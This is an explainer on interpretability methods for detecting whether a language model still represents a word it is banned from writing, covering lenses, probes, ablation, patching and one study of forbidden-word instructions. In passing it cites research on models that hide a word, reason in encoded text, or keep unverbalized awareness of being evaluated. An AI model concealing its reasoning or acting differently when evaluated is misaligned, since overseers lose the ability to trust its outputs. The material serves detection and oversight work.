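The Jacobian lens replaces the learned map with a measured one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) and tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, its entries are the rates at which each number in the final vector changes when each number in the vector at layer $\ell$ changes slightly.

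A nudge at position $t$ can affect the final vector at that position and, through attention, at every later one. The size of the effect also depends on the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over prompts, over positions $t$, and over present and later positions $t'$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

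This gives one square matrix per layer, which goes in front of the usual steps:

$$\operatorname{lens}_J(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U \operatorname{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, gives the logit lens. The standard way to estimate $J_\ell$ uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text that resembles the model's training data. This takes one backward pass (the computation that yields derivatives) for each number in the vector, but the estimation only has to be done once per model.

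The two changes to the toy model show how the lenses differ.

| What the remaining layers do | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens | Real output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate (0.2, 1) clockwise by 90° | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Add (−1, 0.8) to (1.4, 0.6) | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.09 |

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both undo the rotation, but only the tuned lens includes the constant shift. The Jacobian measures how small changes to a vector affect the output, and adding the same amount to every vector doesn't alter that effect. The Jacobian lens therefore shows what the state at layer 2 contributes, without what the last layer adds regardless of that state.

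The logit and tuned lenses estimate which token comes next, but the Jacobian lens also averages over later positions, so it estimates which tokens the vector would, in an average context, make the model more likely to write now or later. In a sequence of 128 tokens, only 128 of the 8,256 pairs match a position with itself, and the rest match it with a later one. Those 128 probably count for more than their share, since the residual stream carries a vector directly to later layers at its own position.

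The difference is visible when Sonnet 4.5 counts to five. Gurnee and colleagues found "halfway" and "done" among the readings, although neither word appears in the prompt or the answer. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical account of the method, describes the reading as an expectation over anticipated outputs and separates it into tokens expected soon and key concepts. A high reading for "Paris" at "The capital of France is" could reflect the next word, the subject of the next few sentences, or both. Gurnee and colleagues also computed one version of the matrix for the present position only and another for later positions only. Comparing the two versions for a blocked token would help distinguish these possibilities.

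To follow a single token, one doesn't need the whole vocabulary. As *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains, the linear part of the final normalisation can go into the unembedding matrix, which gives each token a readout vector $u$. The token's lens vector is then

$$v = J_\ell^{\top} u$$

and its dot product with $h_\ell$ gives the token's score, up to a scaling that depends on the state. This is cheap enough to run on a long ban list at every position, but it doesn't yield a rank.

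#### Words that are not one token

All three lenses score tokens, and the Jacobian lens has vectors only for concepts that have a token of their own. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism". If the word splits into several tokens and the lens shows "photo", the reading could refer to photoperiodism or to photographs. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer words and phrases. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language-model agents that give in to a majority, uses a simpler rule. It represents a name by the first token of each main word, takes the best rank among those tokens, and discards any token that two competing answers share.

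The choice of words to score can matter as much as the choice of lens. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used Jacobian-lens readings from just before the reply to predict whether a model would write a certain marker. With the same model and lens, the median AUC over four benchmarks was 0.531 for Anthropic's word list and 0.717 for a score based on an extended list. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the marker scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Someone who tried only the first list could have concluded that the activations held almost no signal.

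### How the lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. In each prompt, the model has to work out a concept that is neither in the prompt nor the next token. They number layers from 0 to 100 whatever the model's depth. In one example, the answer is "red", which the model reaches by way of the planet Mars. On this prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments below layer 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" lower in its list, if at all.

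Each lens was scored by how often, over all prompts, the concept appeared among its top tokens at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, beating the logit lens by a small margin on two and a large margin on the other four. The tuned lens did worst overall, and its top tokens almost never included the concept on the two sets where the next token was only a full stop or a line break.

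They also tested whether the directions affect the output. On the multi-step prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses. Swapping one concept for another along the Jacobian lens's directions also changed the answer more often than it did with the other lenses, but the swaps were still unreliable. *J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face article about the method, reports that in one systematic test from the same experiments, an ordinary swap gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials and a double-strength swap in 101.

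The ranking changed when Gurnee and colleagues scored each lens on agreement with the model's actual next-token distribution. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as its training would suggest. The Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens through most of the network, and all three converged in the last few layers.

This reversal matters for blocked tokens because "Paris" after "The capital of France is" is the predicted output, not an intermediate concept. The Jacobian lens is better at finding intermediate concepts, but that doesn't make it better at estimating how likely the model was to write "Paris" next. The last layer already gives that probability exactly at the step where an output filter acts. The Jacobian lens is more useful at positions where the blocked word is no longer the likely next token but may still influence the text.

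The developers of the Jacobian lens ran this comparison on Anthropic's own models, with concepts chosen to be single tokens. Evidence from others is more limited but consistent with theirs. *J-Space* ran both lenses on Google's gemma-3-4b-pt, a 34-layer model, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it at layer 25. The Jacobian lens came from Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability tools, which had fitted it on 616 passages of Wikipedia text. This test used a single prompt, so it confirms that the method runs on an open model but is only weak evidence of how well it works.

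*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for correct answers that the model Minerva-7B had not written. It ran the same procedure with both lenses and counted an answer as found if its token ranked in the top ten. On four prompts, the answer was found with the Jacobian lens but not with the logit lens. In all four, the token ranked 8th or 9th with the Jacobian lens and between 17th and 21st with the logit lens. These are all high ranks in a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, and with a cut-off at 25, both lenses would have found all four answers.

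A lens is also specific to the weights it was fitted on. The existing Gemma lens was fitted on the base model, so *Silent Dissent* fitted a new one on the instruction-tuned version it was testing, using only 100 sequences. That is probably enough for many purposes, since Gurnee and colleagues found that even 10 prompts gave better results than the other two lenses. The method is also still changing, and readings from different versions may not be comparable. The J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, which *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes, keeps one matrix per layer but estimates it differently. *U-Space* (2026) compares the Jacobian lens with the R-Lens of Blank and colleagues, which changes only the backward pass.

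### Does a high reading mean that the model was going to write the token?

A high lens probability for a word doesn't necessarily mean that the model was about to write that word before being blocked. Cases without any blocking are a good way to test this, because if a word has a high lens probability there and the model still doesn't write it, blocking can't be the reason.

In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) had models transliterate words, or write them in another script. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the logit lens showed pieces of the word in Latin letters ("ka", "adu" and "va") between layers 20 and 40, before the model wrote the word in Devanagari. To measure how common this is, they calculated the share of generation steps at which a Latin-letter piece was the lens's top token with a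 lens probability above 0.1. Such pieces appeared at non-trivial rates in the upper layers for all five target scripts, averaged over about 130 words, and in all five models tested.

No filter had removed "ka", and the five worked examples in each prompt made clear which script to use. The Latin pieces may just be a stage in the computation, perhaps a representation of how the word sounds. Gurgurov and colleagues treat the readings as a sign of what one can decode, not as direct causal evidence.

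But the lens doesn't rule out the other explanation, that Latin script is a real competitor which later layers suppress. Another experiment in the same study gives this explanation some support. The researchers switched off the ten attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) with the most influence on script. The model then answered 20% of native-script prompts in Latin letters, while the reverse never happened. This evidence required an intervention, since the lens readings would have looked the same without the effect.

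Datta and colleagues studied prompts such as "The number of 'p's in apple is", where the correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3. The small models they tested were right about a third of the time, which is no better than guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1". Yet probes at the end of the word recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers. Probe accuracy dropped below 80% at the end of the prompt, where Qwen2.5-3B produces its answer.

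To find out where the correct count was lost, they applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers and tracked the gap

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

Datta and colleagues took readings before the attention part and before the feed-forward part of each layer, to attribute each change to one or the other. In the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B, attention widened the gap by about 9 percentage points and the feed-forward part by about 8. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, nearly all of the effect, about 7.5 points, came from the last feed-forward part. They conclude that late layers suppress a correct answer the model has already computed.

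The gap in probability between the wrong and correct counts can't establish late suppression on its own. It must end up positive, because Datta and colleagues selected wrong answers, and it can grow without any change in which answer is ahead. If the wrong count leads by exactly one logit at every layer, the two probabilities might be 0.020 and 0.007 early on, when the lens spreads its probability over many tokens, which is a gap of 0.013. Near the output, when most of the probability is on numbers, they might be 0.60 and 0.22. The gap is then 0.38, about thirty times larger, though the correct count was never ahead and its logit never fell further behind. Comparing the two logits at each layer would distinguish this case from real suppression. Datta and colleagues do use logit differences in their activation-patching experiments, where one attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B made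 the answer worse when given activations from a prompt for which the count was correct. This supports late suppression, though the effect was modest, at around 10 to 15% of the difference between the two prompts.

The suppression, if it is real, is part of how these models ordinarily compute, and nobody imposed it. A token can become more likely in the middle layers and then lose to another token at the final layer without being blocked, so this pattern does not show that blocking occurred.

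The top token can also be a poor description of what a vector does. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 vector at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. When they copied that vector into the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris", rather than to "France" as the top token would suggest.

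### Baselines for a reading

A lens probability for a blocked token means little without a comparison. Suppose a researcher bans "Paris" in the prompt and reads one middle layer just before the answer. In this invented example, each cell gives the token's rank and its lens probability.

| Token | With the ban | Without the ban |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 6 (0.020) | 2 (0.150) |
| "Rome" | 30 (0.004) | 35 (0.003) |
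| "xylophone" | 21,000 (near 0) | 22,000 (near 0) |

"Xylophone" shows where an unrelated token falls, which helps guard against a lens that is biased towards certain tokens everywhere. A real study would need more than one such token, and words as common as "Paris" would make the comparison fairer. If "Rome" had risen as high as "Paris", the reading would show only that the prompt is about capital cities.

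The right-hand column shows the same context without suppression. In the example, the ban lowers "Paris" but leaves it far above "Rome". This doesn't show that the preference survives, because the ban contains the word "Paris". A prompt that mentions "Paris" without forbidding it would show how much of the reading comes from the mention. For trained suppression, the weights from before and after training each need their own fitted lens. An output filter leaves the activations unchanged, so the comparison has to use a different text in which the model has no reason to prefer "Paris".

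A study should report both rank and probability because they mislead in different situations. If a layer spreads its probability over many tokens, even the top token may have a lens probability of only 0.01, which hides the fact that it ranks first. Rank hides the size of the gap when one token has a probability of 0.999 and the second-ranked token has at most 0.001. Rank is safer for comparing layers because it doesn't depend on how sharply each layer concentrates its probability.

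The researcher should choose the layers, positions and spellings before looking at the results. If ranks were random in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a given token would be in the top ten at one layer and position about once in 5,000 readings. Searching 25 layers and 20 positions would raise the chance of at least one hit to about 9%, and accepting any of the six variants of "Paris" would raise it to about 45%. Real ranks are neither random nor independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. The researcher should therefore run the same search, with the same number of variants, on the unrelated words and count how often they reach the top ten.

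## Detecting a blocked concept with probes and features

Lenses score tokens, so they can miss an idea that has no token of its own, or one that the model stores in a direction the unembedding matrix maps to zero. As an example of the second case, if the toy model's vectors had a third coordinate and every row of its unembedding matrix had a zero there, the states (1.4, 0.6, 0) and (1.4, 0.6, 3) would produce the same logits, and the logit lens would give "Paris" 0.61 for both. If the third coordinate were high whenever the text concerned the French capital, a tool that learns from examples could detect that, but the logit lens couldn't.

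### Three readouts for a concept

A logistic probe gives each activation vector $h$ a score between 0 and 1:

$$f(h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the score is close to 1 on positive examples, where the concept is present, and close to 0 on negative ones. With $w = (0, 0, 2)$ and $b = -3$, the two states in the toy model would score 0.05 and 0.95.

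In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained such probes for 17 concepts. For "white bear", one positive example is "A polar bear stood near the ice shelf." A matched negative keeps the setting but replaces the bear with a seal. Hard negatives come closer to the concept without naming it, as in "The arctic predator searched near the shoreline."

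Ramnauth and Scassellati's library has on average 24 positive examples, 24 matched negatives and 10 hard negatives per concept. The vectors of their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, have 4,096 numbers, and a linear probe with that many weights can almost always separate 58 examples, however they are labeled. High accuracy on the training examples is therefore not evidence that the model represents the concept. They tested their probes on held-out prompts and reported the AUC, among other measures.

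A probe score estimates how likely a vector is to be a positive example, given the mix of examples in training. It is not a token probability. If half the training examples for a Paris probe were positive, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. In ordinary text where one position in 100 concerns Paris, the same vector would have odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. That is the probability that the text concerns Paris, and the next word could still be "the".

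A concept vector requires less fitting. One averages the activations on texts about Paris and subtracts the average on comparable texts about other cities:

$$v = \operatorname{mean}(h \mid \text{Paris}) - \operatorname{mean}(h \mid \text{other cities})$$

The score of a new vector is its cosine similarity with $v$, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This works for names of any length, whereas a lens has to look for one token of the name, such as "Sally" or "Ride". *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) describes a vector for the full name "Sally Ride", taken from the activations at its last token. When the model reasoned in encoded text, the similarity in the middle layers peaked around the places that discussed her.

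Cosine similarity can be misleading when one coordinate of $h$ is much larger than the others. Suppose one coordinate is about 100 in every state and the others are about 1. That coordinate makes up nearly the whole length of $h$, so the cosine with $v$ stays near zero whatever the text is about. Subtracting the model's average activation from $h$ first solves this. The cosines of unrelated concept vectors are also a better baseline than zero.

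The third readout is a feature, one of the components into which a sparse autoencoder splits the activations. The strength of feature $j$ is typically

$$a_j = \max(0,\; e_j^\top h + c_j)$$

where training sets $e_j$ and $c_j$ without any labels. This can bring up concepts that nobody thought to look for, but someone then has to find the feature for Paris, and there may be several or none. In the Taboo study by Candussio and colleagues, the sentence used to pick each feature called the word forbidden. With about 65,000 features to choose from, one that responds to forbidden things in general could come out on top for every word. Running the same sentence with "Lyon" and "Rome" would expose it.

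If the concept is known in advance, a sparse feature may have no advantage over a probe. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which sparse-autoencoder features did not consistently outperform simple linear baselines on probing tasks.

### Designing a probe for "Paris"

The choice of examples determines what the probe measures. A probe trained on positive examples that contain the word "Paris" would learn to recognise the token. Better positives are unfinished texts that lead to the word, such as "The Louvre stands in the city of". The matched negative is "The Colosseum stands in the city of", and a hard negative could be "The largest city on the Rhône after Lyon is", which is about France but leads to a different word.

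Whoever builds the probe must also decide how to label texts like "The river that flows past the Louvre is the", which concerns Paris but continues with "Seine". Labeling such texts as positives trains the probe to detect the topic, while labeling them as negatives makes it learn something closer to the upcoming word. Neither choice is wrong, but only the second bears directly on whether the model was about to write "Paris".

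The labels on hard negatives need care for the same reason. In the published example from Ramnauth and Scassellati's library, "predator associated with sea ice" is an indirect description of the white bear, while the sentence about the arctic predator is a hard negative. A probe trained on these labels learns to reject wording very close to what it should later detect.

The test set should contain landmarks and sentence patterns that the training set lacks. If "Louvre" appears in both, a probe that memorised "Louvre" will pass. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a strict version that leaves entire types of scenario out of training. It also helps to have more than one author write the examples. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes datasets built to keep the concept's label from leaking into the text, but lists as a limitation that one language model wrote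 all the examples from a single prompt.

The vectors should come from the last position before the answer and from each position in the answer, with a separate probe for each layer. Researchers can choose which layer to report using a third set of examples, separate from the training and test sets.

### When the probe detects the prompt

If a study of instructed suppression averages the activations over all positions before applying the probe, the result includes the prompt's own mention of the word. For a linear probe, the raw score of the average is the average of the raw scores:

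$$w^\top \bar h + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w^\top h_i + b\right)$$

Suppose a prompt and its answer have 20 positions. "Paris" and the three prompt tokens after it each have a raw score of 8, and the other 16 positions, including the whole answer, each have −1. The average is (32 − 16)/20 = 0.8, which $\sigma$ turns into 0.69. The probe is correctly detecting "Paris" in the user's prompt, but the answer alone would score 0.27, the same as if the prompt had never mentioned Paris.

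Ramnauth and Scassellati's averages fit this account. When they pooled over all positions, the score at the peak layer was 0.79 for prompts that prohibited the concept and 0.76 for prompts that requested it.

One remedy is to read activations only from the response. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, did this with models they had trained to hide a word. They also included prompts for uninformative text and unrelated tasks, so that clues in the answer could not explain all of the results. Reading only the response excludes the activations at the mention itself, but attention can still copy them into the response positions.

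Another option is to leave the word out of the prompt. Output filters and trained suppression allow this, but an instruction has to identify its target somehow. Ramnauth and Scassellati tried "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions." They correctly argue that lexical overlap can't explain a high score under this instruction. However, a model that interprets the description correctly will represent a white bear whether or not it was going to write about one, so the confound remains in another form.

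As with a lens, it is better to compare the ban with a prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it. Ramnauth and Scassellati used "Include white bear in the description." This asks the model to write the word, so the comparison changes both the instruction and the content of the answer. A neutral sentence such as "This question comes from a reader in Paris" avoids that problem. A ban on an unrelated word shows whether the probe responds to prohibitions in general.

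One can then put each of these sentences before two questions, only one of which has "Paris" as its answer. The table gives invented raw scores at the last position before the answer.

| Added sentence | Capital of France? | Capital of Italy? | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | −3.0 | 5.0 |
| Neutral mention of "Paris" | 2.9 | −1.2 | 4.1 |
| Ban on "Paris" | 2.4 | −1.0 | 3.4 |
| Ban on "xylophone" | 1.9 | −3.1 | 5.0 |

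The ban raises the score for Paris from 2.0 to 2.4 in the first column, but it also raises the score by 2.0 on the Italian question, where the model has no reason to answer "Paris". The first column alone therefore doesn't show that the ban made Paris more prominent. The last column compares questions that have the same added sentence. The French question still makes Paris easier to read under the ban, though less so than with a neutral mention, and the unrelated ban changes nothing.

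The differences use raw scores because $\sigma$ compresses differences near 0 and 1. The last column may also reflect factors other than preference. A question about France may increase how much information attention copies from the word "Paris" in the prompt, and a score that is already high may have less room to rise.

### Controls on the probe

These comparisons can't help if the probe learned the wrong thing in training. A simple check is to shuffle the labels of the training examples, train the probe again and test it against the true labels. The AUC should be near 0.5. A higher value suggests that information leaked between the training and test examples, or that the researcher picked the best of many layers.

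Shuffling the labels can't expose a misleading cue in the text, because it also breaks the link between the cue and the label. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, describes a set of 400 prompts that researchers had used to test whether models represent being evaluated. A classifier that saw only which words each prompt contained separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.993. With shuffled labels it scored 0.515, so the shuffled control would not have revealed the problem. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore requires both randomised labels and the strongest possible classifier built from the surface text as controls. For the Paris probe, the second control might show that the positive examples contain more French names.

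Hewitt and Liang introduced a stricter use of random labels, the control task, in 2019. It gives the probe arbitrary labels that it can learn only by memorising, such as one fixed random label per word. Barez and colleagues explain that a probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with an accuracy of 0.90 on the real task and 0.85 on the control task has a selectivity of only 0.05, so its 0.90 is poor evidence that the model represents the concept.

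Probes also need a control for position in the text. If most positives come from the first token of an answer and most negatives from later tokens, a probe can succeed by detecting position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a control that shuffles labels only among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes at the layers used in the main analysis outperformed this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position.

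Concept vectors need a different control because nobody trains them on labels. Noël starts from pairs of activations, $a_i$ with the concept and $b_i$ without it, and gives each difference a random sign:

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i \in \{-1, +1\}$$

The resulting vector comes from the same prompts but lacks the contrast that gave the original its meaning. Noël checked published scores that measured the largest distance of the AUC from 0.5 at any layer. Averaged over random signs, the meaningless vectors reached between 70% and 116% of those scores.

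Noël also built vectors for one concept from 36 pairs of wordings. Vectors from the same wording but different halves of the items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for vectors from different wordings. Adding more landmarks to a single sentence pattern would therefore do little to show that a Paris vector represents Paris. It is better to use several patterns and report the score for each. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models needs about nine wordings, even when the differences between the models are rather large.

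Probe results can also mislead when models have been trained to suppress a word. Bersia and Gaintseva's probes identified the hidden word almost perfectly, but activations from the same trained models appeared in both the training and test data. They point out that, since each model had only one hidden word, the probes may have detected which model produced the activations rather than the word itself. To rule this out, one could train several models to avoid the same word, such as "Paris", and test the probes on models that weren't used to train them.

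A low score after all these controls shows only that this kind of probe couldn't detect the concept at that layer and position, so the model may still represent it.

### From decodable to used

Suppose that a probe passes every control and finds "Paris" in the response after a ban. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. The probe can read "Paris" from the activations.
2. The activations therefore contain information about Paris.
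3. Later computation uses the information that activations contain.
4. The information about Paris therefore affects what the model writes.

The third premise fails. In the toy model, the probe reads the third coordinate almost perfectly, but if no later layer uses that coordinate, setting it to zero doesn't change the output. Barez and colleagues note that real activations can similarly contain information left over from earlier processing.

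The evidence is mixed on the weaker claim that later computation usually uses what a probe finds. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) takes a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and splits it into sparse features. It ranks the features by how closely they matched the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's behaviour depended on them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of features that ranked high only on matching the probe and 1% for random ones. The probe had picked up some features that the model used and others that it hardly used.

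*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to a concept in the input from features that push the output towards it. The first kind had relatively little effect on the output. So when a model is told not to write "Paris", a feature that responds to the word in the instruction may have little influence on whether the model writes it.

### Testing the effect on the output

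One way to intervene is ablation, which removes the component of $h$ along the probe's direction. With $u$ for that direction, scaled to length 1,

$$h' = h - (u^\top h)\,u$$

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that a model may still need a concept even if ablating the direction a probe reads leaves the output unchanged. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no fact $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Ablation leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new probe can read the second copy, and so can the model. A large change in the output is also hard to interpret, because the model may depend on the first copy even though the second still holds the information.

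Jiang found the same thing in small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. After ablation, a new probe recovered essentially the original accuracy in nearly every case. Jiang then kept fitting probes and removing their directions until new probes failed or the limit of 100 directions was reached. On two tasks, the models had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when a single direction was removed. Removing the whole set eliminated between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 4%.

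In one training run of the tenth combination, the accuracy of new probes fell to chance after 23 removals, but the model's own accuracy didn't drop. Probes had been able to read the information at that layer, but the model didn't need it there.

For "Paris", an ablation also has to cover more than one position. If a researcher erases the concept only at the first response token, the cache still holds the keys and values from "France" and from the ban itself, and later layers can retrieve the concept from them. A null result at a single position is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept. Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to which layer to ablate. In the language model Pythia-160M, Jiang's probe for bracket depth was most accurate at layer 11, but ablating its direction did the most damage at layer 7. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through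 Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe with ceiling accuracy at every layer of Chameleon-7B, although interventions had their largest effect at layer 5.

Activation patching tests whether a representation is enough to produce an effect. One runs the model on the French question, takes the component along $u$, and puts it into a run on the Italian question:

$$h' = h_{\text{Italy}} + \left(u^\top h_{\text{France}} - u^\top h_{\text{Italy}}\right)u$$

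If the probability of "Paris" rises, that component can promote the word in this context. The model may not need it, though, because other routes may lead to the same answer. Patching the whole vector usually has a larger effect but is less specific, since the vector also carries the topic, the grammar and everything else about the French question. Patching one direction can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant, as happened in earlier work that Jiang cites.

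A steering test adds different multiples of $u$ to $h$ and checks whether the output changes in proportion. A clear response is evidence that the direction can influence the text. But if $u$ resembles the readout vector of "Paris", adding enough of it near the last layer will raise the word's logit whether or not the model uses that direction on its own. The result is more convincing if the multiples stay within the range that occurs in ordinary runs and the test includes random directions of the same length for comparison.

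A null result from steering can also mislead. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout from one direction recovered the true answer perfectly, while small doses of steering had no consistent effect on how often the model told the truth. But the model never told the truth in the unsteered trials, so the test could detect only an increase. Blocking creates the same problem, because text written under a ban list never contains "Paris", and no ablation can make the word less frequent. The experiment has to measure the logit of "Paris" before the filter, or the probabilities of the words that follow the substitute token.

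## The probability of a word the model is told not to use

Unlike an output filter, an instruction not to use a word can raise or lower the probability that the network itself computes for the word. Rana measured this change in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model from Alibaba. As before, $P_0$ is the probability that the answer begins with the word without a ban, and $P_1$ is the same probability with the ban. The 2,500 prompts include questions of fact, everyday knowledge and idioms such as "A bird in the hand is worth two in the ____", where the forbidden word is "bush". Rana also sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the ban, 40,000 in all, and counted those that contained the forbidden word.

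| $P_0$ | Prompts | Answers with the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% |

Rana fitted a logistic curve to the samples,

$$p = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)$$

which gives a violation rate of 5% for a word with no prior probability and 45% for a word that the model was certain to write. Individual prompts vary widely around this curve.

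If the instruction had no effect, the violation rate would roughly equal $P_0$. It would be at least 80% in the bottom row, where Rana found 44%, and at least 60% in the row above, where Rana found 22%. The instruction therefore prevents many violations, even though it often fails. Its benefit is unclear only in the top row, because the 5.4% violation rate is within that row's range of $P_0$.

For the internal measurements, Rana divided the prompts by the model's greedy answer, the one produced by always taking the most probable token. The forbidden word appeared in 624 of these answers (the failures) and was absent from the other 1,876 (the successes). For prompts with a high $P_0$, the instruction lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on average in successes and by only 0.19 in failures. When prompts with similar $P_0$ were compared across the whole range, the drop was 0.63 smaller in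 failures than in successes.

### Where successes and failures separate

Rana applied the logit lens at the last position before the answer and tracked the first token of the forbidden word. Its lens probability stayed near zero up to layer 21, whatever the outcome. After that the curves separated, and for prompts with a high $P_0$ they ended at 0.86 in failures and 0.22 in successes. (The 0.22 is more than the 0.90 drop would leave, presumably because other words can share the first token.)

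The logit lens must match the model's output at the last layer, so these end points give no information beyond which prompts failed. How late the curves separate is more informative, although the lens often misses information in earlier layers.

To find out which parts of the late layers make the difference, Rana used direct logit attribution, which works because the final residual stream is a sum. If $f_\ell$ is what the feed-forward part of layer $\ell$ adds, its contribution to the logit of the forbidden word $X$ is

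$$c_\ell = \frac{\gamma \odot f_\ell}{\operatorname{rms}(h)} \cdot W_U[X]$$

Here $h$ is the final vector, $\operatorname{rms}(h)$ is its root mean square, $\gamma$ is the list of factors in the final normalisation, and $W_U[X]$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for the word's first token. The same formula works for attention, and all the contributions add up to the final logit.

The feed-forward parts pushed towards the word in all the late layers, with and without the ban. Attention pushed against it in layers 25 to 27 when the ban was present. These are the average contributions of layer 27, the last one, with the ban and with $P_0$ of at least 0.8:

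| | Attention | Feed-forward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | −1.18 | +9.66 | +8.48 |
| Failures | −0.78 | +12.43 | +11.65 |

This layer contributes 3.17 more logits in failures than in successes, and 2.77 of those come from its feed-forward part. Without the ban, its contributions are nearly identical for the two groups of prompts, so the difference depends on the instruction.

Attention may have a larger effect than direct attribution measures, because the method credits each part only with what it adds to the logit itself. If attention brings in information about the ban and the feed-forward part then raises the "Paris" logit by less, the method assigns the whole change to the feed-forward part. The contributions also leave out rival tokens such as "Lyon", whose logits the same layer may be raising just as much.

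### What the patching shows

Rana then ran the prompts with the ban and replaced the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, with its value from the run without the ban. The table gives the resulting change in the probability of the banned word's first token, for 125 successes and 125 failures.

| Layer patched | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | under 0.01 either way | under 0.01 either way |
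| 18–19 | −0.01 to 0.00 | +0.01 to +0.03 |
| 20–23 | −0.05 to −0.14 | +0.01 to +0.06 |
| 24–25 | −0.14 to −0.15 | +0.02 to +0.07 |
| 26–27 | −0.11 to −0.14 | +0.24 to +0.38 |

The largest increase, +0.38 at layer 27, follows from how the patch works. Only the normalisation and the unembedding matrix come after that layer, so patching there reproduces the output of the run without the ban. The increase therefore equals the amount by which the ban had lowered the token's probability in these successes.

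Patching layer 25 restores at most 0.07 of the 0.38, so the last two layers must be able to rebuild most of the suppression. They can do this by reading the instruction from other positions through attention. Patching layer 26 restores 0.24, and the last layer removes the other 0.14. Replacing only the attention output of a single layer never changed the probability by more than 0.10, so the suppression doesn't depend on any one layer's attention at this position.

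In failures the signs are reversed, and removing the effect of the ban makes the word less likely. Rana takes this as consistent with priming, in which the instruction makes the word more likely by mentioning it. But the result depends heavily on which prompts were tested. Rana chose 50 from each of the five ranges of $P_0$, half of them failures where possible, so only about a fifth of the patched failures had a $P_0$ above 0.8, compared with 438 of the 624 failures (70%) in the full set. The test therefore includes many failures on words that were unlikely to begin with, and such a word can hardly become the model's top answer unless its probability rises.

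In failures, patching the vector at layers 20 to 23 already lowers the word's final probability by 0.05 to 0.14, although the lens shows almost nothing up to layer 21. Some of the information favouring the word is evidently present before the lens can detect it.

These figures come from the second version of Rana's paper, for which Rana reran every experiment. In the first version, the lens normalised the last layer's vector twice, and the patching reused a cache that earlier patches had altered. The first version also measured $P_0$ incorrectly, by adding up overlapping variants of a word, so its numbers are not comparable with these.

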